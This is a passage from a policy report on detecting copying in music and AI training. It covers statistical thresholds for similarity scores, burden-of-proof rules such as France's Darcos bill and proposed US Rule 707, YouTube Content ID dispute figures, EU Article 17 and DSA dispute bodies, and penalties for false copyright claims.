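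Comparing a disputed work with human work from the same genre is the best-supported safeguard for other kinds of score too. False positive rates can change greatly with the material, as the watermark tests on code and web pages showed. The main obstacle is again finding enough comparison works. A false positive limit of one in 900 requires at least 899 songs that the platform knows to be independent, and one in 9,900 requires 9,899. A small folk tradition may not have that many recordings, and it is hard to be sure that none of their writers copied anyone. If the comparison works don't exist, the platform shouldn't remove a song based on its score.

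The threshold must also allow for the number of works or keys searched, since each one is another chance of a coincidence. A simple correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any coincidental match at 1% across 100 million recordings, the rate for each comparison would have to be one in 10 billion. Nurlanov and colleagues' leak-tracing system came close to its 1% target after a correction of this kind, but its designers had created the marks and could calculate the odds of a coincidence, which nobody can do as precisely for two melodies. It would be more practical to run the full search on songs known to be independent and record the best match for each. The platform would then compare a new song's best match with those, and this comparison would already account for the size of the database.

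Requiring two methods to agree could also help, but only if they make different mistakes. If two methods with unrelated errors each matched 10% of independently written songs, both would match only 1% of them, and the chance of copying after a double match would be about 50% instead of 9%. If one method imitated the other, the chance would stay at about 9%. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for image generators that estimates the effect of removing a training image, and a much faster tool trained to reproduce its rankings. The faster tool kept most of the original's accuracy, but its agreement with the original is not independent confirmation. Methods from different families often disagree about influence, so a platform that required agreement would reject many claims, including some correct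 ones, but it would stop claimants from reporting only the most favourable method.

The evidence for discounting common material is weaker. The melody algorithm that does this agreed with the courts only slightly more often than simple note matching did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The legal argument is stronger, since courts already exclude unprotected material. However, software that discounted every familiar element could miss a distinctive combination of them.

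Corroborating evidence adds information that the score doesn't contain. Suppose 10% of independent songs match, as in the blues example, and the platform learns that the accused songwriter had heard the earlier song. Everyone who copied it had heard it. If only 1% of other songwriters had, only about 10 of the 990 coincidental matches would remain, and the chance of copying would rise from 9% to 91%. If the earlier song was a hit that everybody had heard, the chance would stay at 9%. This assumes that songwriters who have heard the song are no more likely to match it by coincidence, which may be untrue for fans of the same genre. The example still shows why courts ask about access, and why a platform should too before it imposes a serious penalty.

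### Who should have to prove what

Automated systems can reverse copyright's usual burden of proof and leave a songwriter to show that she didn't copy. She may have drafts or a recording session, but she can't prove that she never heard the song she is accused of copying.

An AI developer is in a different position because it chose its training data and could have kept a list. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that rights holders must prove their work was used while the training data remain largely hidden. An editorial in a French law journal, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), argues that this secrecy defeats the right to a legal remedy. The argument is strong because outsiders can seldom prove that a commercial model was trained on an unmarked work.

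### Presuming that a developer used a work

A French bill sponsored by Senator Laure Darcos would shift the burden of proof to developers in civil disputes. If some clue made it plausible that a developer had used a protected work, the court would presume that it had unless the developer proved otherwise. According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), the clue could come from the system's development, deployment or output. An output that resembles a song might therefore be enough, although the bill would leave courts to decide what is plausible.

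The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, after the Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, had given a generally favourable opinion (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The full Assembly was due to consider the bill the next day but ran out of time (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). The bill was still not law in early December.

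The European Union has no such presumption either. In March, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asked the European Commission to propose one. It would apply when a developer had not fully disclosed the protected works it used, which the Parliament wants listed individually. A developer that lost in court would also pay the rights holder's reasonable costs. The resolution, which isn't binding, passed by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). An earlier draft would not have let developers rebut the presumption. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls the change more proportionate, which is right, since an irrebuttable presumption would make a developer liable even if its records showed it had never used the work.

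In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises only to investigate ways to strengthen rights holders' position and to explore other ways to get them information, without committing itself to a presumption.

Developers object that they can't prove a negative. A critic argued in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the French bill would demand impossible proof, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill and prefers a tax, according to Le Fil IA. Industry groups have warned that some AI models could leave France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they gave no examples.

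The objection is weak for a company that built its own model and can search a full list of its training files. The search might miss an altered copy or a long quotation on someone else's website, so a court should accept a careful search and not require certainty. The objection is much stronger for a small company that adapted another developer's model and never saw the original training data. A fair law would let such a company answer for the data it added and direct the claimant to the original developer for the rest. Companies that trained models before such a law existed may also have deleted records they weren't required to keep.

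In France, *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed exempting developers from the presumption if they met the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The amendment, which failed, would have given developers certainty, but those duties require only a summary of the training data. For websites, the European Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of domains they collected from, and smaller ones to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a guitarist's recordings were on her own small website, the site could easily be missing from the list, and under the amendment she would also have lost the presumption.

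The French presumption concerns use, not infringement. A developer might have used a work lawfully, because EU law allows some automated analysis of protected works unless their owners have opted out. The presumption also doesn't establish how much a work influenced any output, so it is no basis for dividing royalties. A developer can rebut it by searching its records, but a songwriter accused of copying has nothing comparable to search, so the presumption shouldn't apply to individual creators.

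### AI evidence in American courts

Daily Journal's *You can't cross-examine a machine* reports that litigants increasingly present AI analysis without an expert witness, including to argue that two works are substantially similar. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply if a publisher's employee runs the software and reads the similarity score to a jury.

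Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability tests to machine output that a party presents without an expert. After public comments, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend the rule for now and wrote a revised draft for further study. Under that draft, the party offering the output would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate, could be enough. The party would also have to give the other side advance notice.

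As an example of such evidence, the committee gives a program that compares two works of art. Its draft guidance would have judges consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opposing party has enough information to challenge it. An exact fingerprint match for a recording could probably pass, but a proprietary influence score with no published comparison against retraining probably could not. A watermark detector with no published error rates would also have difficulty passing.

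The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others told the committee that parties are already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that there is a gap but would fill it with the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. He would extend that rule to statements by AI, according to Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Requiring an expert therefore seems better for similarity scores, since the songwriter's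 lawyer could at least question someone about the error rate.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence.

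The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party who claims that AI fabricated a photograph would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the photograph would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Requiring evidence from the accuser first is a sensible model for platforms too. That requirement wouldn't fully protect a photographer whose picture had a forged watermark, because a positive detector result might satisfy the first step.

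Both drafts would apply only in federal court, so they would not have helped Murphy Campbell, whose revenue YouTube redirected without any court considering the claim.

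## Appeals, penalties and outside checks

An uploader who believes a Content ID claim is wrong must first ask the claimant to withdraw it. YouTube passes on the messages, holds the disputed revenue and enforces the deadlines. It leaves the two sides to settle who owns the music, or a court if neither gives way.

### From dispute to court

Suppose a singer's video of a public domain ballad earns $10 a day and receives a mistaken copyright claim on 1 March. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* and *Appeal a Content ID claim* describe how she can contest it.

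1. She files a dispute. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If it doesn't reply, the claim lapses.
2. If the claimant reinstates the claim, she can appeal. The claimant then has seven days and can't simply reinstate the claim again. It has to release it, let it lapse or send a formal removal request under copyright law.
3. A valid removal request takes the video down and puts a strike on her channel. If the claimant schedules the removal for a week later, she can avoid the strike by cancelling her appeal, which leaves the claim in place, or by deleting the video.
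4. After a removal, she can send a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video. The claimant then has 10 business days to show that it has gone to court. If it hasn't, YouTube restores the video.

If the claim blocks her video, she can skip the first step. If the claimant uses all its time at every stage, the process takes about seven weeks, plus any time she and YouTube take. Some creators told EFF in 2021 that YouTube took far longer than 30 days to release a claim. The claimant can also send a removal request at any point, so even a first dispute carries some risk of a strike.

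YouTube holds a video's revenue during a Content ID dispute, but according to its page *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, it holds the revenue from the first day of the claim only if the creator disputes within five days. If a claim is made on 1 March and the creator doesn't notice it until 21 March, the $200 earned in the first 20 days goes to the claimant, and the page describes no way to get it back. If the claimant reinstates the claim after a dispute, the creator has five days to appeal before YouTube releases the held money to the claimant.

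### What the dispute figures measure

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, according to TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's transparency report. Of these disputes, 67.42% ended in the uploader's favour, as did 75% of appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

The edition of YouTube's report for the second half of 2023 gives the numbers at each stage.

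| Stage | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders challenged 0.42% |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 66% succeeded |
| Failed disputes | 1,405,147 | Uploaders appealed 6% |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | 54% succeeded |
| Failed appeals | 81,833 | In 84%, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 | Uploaders sent counter notifications against 22% |
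| Counter notifications | 2,996 | Fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

Most people who lost a dispute gave up. Some had presumably realised that the claim was valid, and others may have feared a strike, but the figures don't show how many people were in each group. YouTube also rejects many counter notifications because they lack required details, such as the sender's address, or don't explain the sender's right to use the material. It forwarded to the claimant only 21% of all counter notifications sent in that period, including those against removals unrelated to Content ID.

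YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire. The published success rate combines both outcomes, which are equally good for the uploader. But an expired claim may have been valid, because a company with thousands of disputes could reasonably ignore one over a video that earns a few cents. Failed disputes are no better as evidence of whether claims are valid, since they show only that the claimant stood by its own claim.

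*YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021), a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, uses the number of successful disputes as a minimum for the number of unjustified claims. This gave about 2.2 million for the first half of 2021, and the same calculation gives about 8.7 million for 2025. It isn't a strict minimum, since a dispute can also succeed when the claimant lets the claim lapse. The true number is probably still higher, because few people who receive a wrongful claim dispute it.

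The low dispute rate therefore says little about accuracy. If only people with wrongful claims filed disputes, then:

dispute rate = share of claims that are wrong × share of wronged uploaders who dispute

A dispute rate of 0.5% could mean that 0.5% of claims are wrong and every affected uploader disputes them, or that 10% are wrong and one affected uploader in 20 does. The second possibility is plausible because fear of strikes deters people from disputing claims. EFF described a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, to avoid spending months fighting.

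Dispute rates also differ between kinds of enforcement. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. In 2024 they disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Removal requests and manual claims may be wrong more often, or uploaders may be more likely to object when they lose a whole video.

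### Europe's rules on automatic blocking

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload platforms directly liable for what their users post. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to get permission from rights holders and to keep out works they have identified. It must also keep lawful uploads available. Jutte (2022) lists the accompanying procedural duties: rights holders must give reasons for their requests, people must review decisions to block or remove uploads, and users must have access to a complaints process, an impartial out-of-court body, and the courts.

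Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike out the blocking duty. It argued that platforms could comply only by filtering every upload automatically, and that algorithms would then block lawful posts before anyone saw them. The Court dismissed the case in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), finding that the directive contained enough safeguards. But according to the CJEU's press release, the directive rules out measures that filter and block lawful content at upload. The judges also said, in a paragraph quoted in IPPT (2022), that a filter that might not adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

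The ruling sets a standard but doesn't specify how software should meet it, and most EU countries haven't added specific rules of their own. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), from a group that campaigns for users' rights, found that five member states had written specific protections against overblocking into law. Another 19 had only restated the general principle, and Italy, Lithuania and Spain had done neither.

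Germany's version, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), is the most detailed. A platform's software may not block an upload that meets three conditions:

- It contains less than half of any other person's work, although it may use a whole image.
- It combines that material with something else.
- The extract is minor, or the user has marked the use as lawful, for example as a quotation or parody.

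A minor extract means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image, in a post that makes little or no money. If the singer uses 12 seconds of a 1990s song in an unpaid talk about folk music, the talk stays up. If she uses 40 seconds, the platform has to warn her before blocking the talk and let her mark the extract as a quotation.

If the rights holder complains, an impartial person must decide within a week, and the talk normally stays online in the meantime. A trusted rights holder can have the talk blocked at once by declaring, after a person has checked, that the use is unlawful and seriously harms the work's commercial value. The platform partly compensates authors for extracts that stay up under this rule.

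The rule does little for independent creators. Reda and Selinger (2021), in *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*, point out that it doesn't protect users against false ownership claims or claims on public domain material, because the software relies on information from claimants. If a stranger registered the singer's own recording, the match would cover the entire song and the exception for extracts wouldn't apply. The rule also concerns blocking, whereas in most Content ID claims the claimant takes the revenue and the video stays online.

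### Independent dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets users appeal a platform's moderation decision to a certified outside body. The service is usually free or cheap for the user, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. Their decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith.

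Appeals Centre Europe, the largest body with published figures, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In most of them, the platform didn't send the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a German body that employs two of the paper's authors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a combined rate for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

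| Decisions | Period | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, only removed content that it reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, with default decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 2025 | 84.4% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 2025 | 72.1% |
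| Dispute bodies' closed cases, reported by the European Commission | First half of 2025 | 52% |

The 59% and 52% from Appeals Centre Europe are the most informative, because a default decision shows only that the platform sent nothing. None of these rates measures how often moderation decisions are wrong overall, since people with good cases are more likely to complain.

Platforms don't always act on a successful appeal. By User Rights' count, platforms handled content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content in the ten months to August 2025, and that the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube has since begun to send some content.

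The bigger problem for someone facing a wrong copyright claim is that Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept copyright disputes. The Commission lists three bodies that cover intellectual property, in Austria, Italy and Greece, and a Hungarian body handles every type of dispute in Hungarian. The overturn rates above don't separate out copyright cases, so although they are good evidence that independent review catches mistakes, they are weak evidence about music claims.

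### Why penalties rarely deter false claims

Section 512(f) of the US copyright statute makes people liable for damages, including legal costs, if they knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice. In 2004 the voting machine company Diebold had to pay $125,000 under this rule to students who had published its leaked emails.

Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*, whose author runs a takedown business, explains why lawsuits over bad takedowns are rare. The victim has to prove what the sender knew, and senders aren't liable for honest mistakes. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the appeals court held that senders must consider fair use. Plagiarism Today thinks the ruling may allow software to do this. A company that relies on a similarity score could then say that it sincerely believed the score. Even a strong case may not be worth bringing, because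 the damages are usually smaller than the cost of a lawsuit.

Section 512(f) also applies only to formal notices. Because Content ID is a private system, a false claim there involves no formal notice unless the claimant later sends a removal request. In the second half of 2023, only 13,486 of about a billion claims led to a removal request after a failed appeal.

Claimants can have little financial incentive to be honest. Suppose someone makes 10,000 false claims that earn $5 each, and uploaders dispute 5% of them and always win. The claimant keeps $47,500. If one false claim in 1,000 led to a penalty, each penalty would have to exceed $4,750 to make the scheme unprofitable.

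Exclusion can work better than damages here because it ends all of a claimant's future income at once. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. Some belong to people who pretend to have made a work before its real author did. When YouTube removes a bad reference file from Content ID, it also releases every claim based on that file, including undisputed ones. A successful dispute releases only the claim on the uploader's own video. YouTube could help many more people by reviewing a reference file whenever several disputes against it succeed.

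German law is stricter than Section 512(f). A claimant who demands that a platform block a public domain work, or who claims somebody else's work as its own to have it blocked, owes damages to the user and the platform even if it was only careless. Platforms must exclude repeat offenders for a reasonable time and try to stop the same public domain work from being blocked again. COMMUNIA found penalties for rights holders' abuse in only two other EU countries, Finland and Lithuania. Like the rule on short extracts, the German provision covers demands to block, so it may not apply to a claimant who only takes the revenue. Nobody seems to have measured whether the German provision reduces false claims.

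### Checks from outside

Frosio, in *Algorithmic Enclosure*, proposes that platforms publish accuracy figures, submit to audits and block automatically only when infringement is obvious. The accuracy figures would be useful only if someone also checked claims that nobody disputed. If independent reviewers drew 1,000 claims at random and found 50 wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. A sample of that size would work for a million claims or 2.5 billion, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample's size when the sample is a tiny part of the total. Most of the expense would come from establishing who owns each work.

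Outsiders can already test a platform by uploading works whose legal status they know, as Arnórsson and colleagues did with 15,740 videos. An auditor could similarly test a distributor's AI screening by submitting recordings made in filmed sessions and counting the rejections. This method is hard to obstruct because it doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but it can't easily show why an error happened or how common errors are across all uploads. German law helps researchers investigate the causes of errors by giving them access to data on how platforms detect and block content. Platforms can charge reasonable costs for this access and refuse it if they have an overriding interest in secrecy.

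The organizations that calculate influence scores also need to be checked for independence. The certification rules for dispute bodies offer a model. A body must be financially independent of both platforms and complainants, it can't tie its members' pay to the outcome, and the national authority can withdraw its certificate. An attribution company owned by a record label would fail a similar test if the label received money based on the company's scores.

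Small creators also need better access to matching tools, but wider access can invite abuse. YouTube has had encouraging results with its Copyright Match Tool, which it opened in October 2021 to anyone who had submitted a valid removal request. In 2025, 173,338 rights holders used the tool. In the second half of 2023, YouTube's reviewers judged 0.96% of removal requests made through the tool to be abusive, compared with 6.17% of those made through the public web form. The tool's users had already made one valid request, which probably explains part of the difference. They also had to decide what to do about each match themselves.

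Murphy Campbell wanted to keep other people from claiming her recordings. YouTube could let musicians register recordings solely to prevent such claims, with no power to claim anyone else's videos. A false registration would then protect one person's uploads instead of taking money from thousands of others.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The table ranks the main safeguards by whether anybody has measured what they do.

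| Safeguard | Evidence | Main finding or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading test works | Tested | Exposed wrong claims on 45% of free classical videos |
| Comparing a score with human work of the same kind | Tested in simulation | At most 1.7% of unmarked texts wrongly attributed |
| Review by an independent body | Tested, mostly outside copyright | Disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review |
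| Disputes decided by the claimant | Tested in use | 67% ended well for uploaders in 2025, but few people used them |
| Wider access, with a person deciding on each match | Indirect | Less abuse than through the public web form |
| Scoring by someone with no stake in the payments | Indirect | A developer cut authors' royalties by altering its model |
| Exclusion and damages for careless claims | Indirect | The weaker US rule rarely deters, and the German rule's effect is unknown |
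| Protecting short extracts from automatic blocking | Indirect | In force in Germany, but its effect is unknown |
| Error rates from random samples of claims | Proposed | No published trial on Content ID |
| Registering recordings only to shield them | Proposed | No trial |

The safeguards ranked highest in the table aren't necessarily the most valuable. Test uploads find errors but don't correct them, and disputes help only the people who file them. Penalties and independent scoring could prevent more harm, but the argument for them is based mainly on incentives.

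The German rule on short extracts would be among the easiest to test. The European Commission began reviewing the 2019 directive in May 2026 (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). It could ask YouTube for the number of blocked uploads and successful disputes in each country, data requested in the 2021 Kluwer post. Comparing Germany with Italy or Spain, before and after the German law took effect, would show whether YouTube blocked fewer short quotations in Germany.
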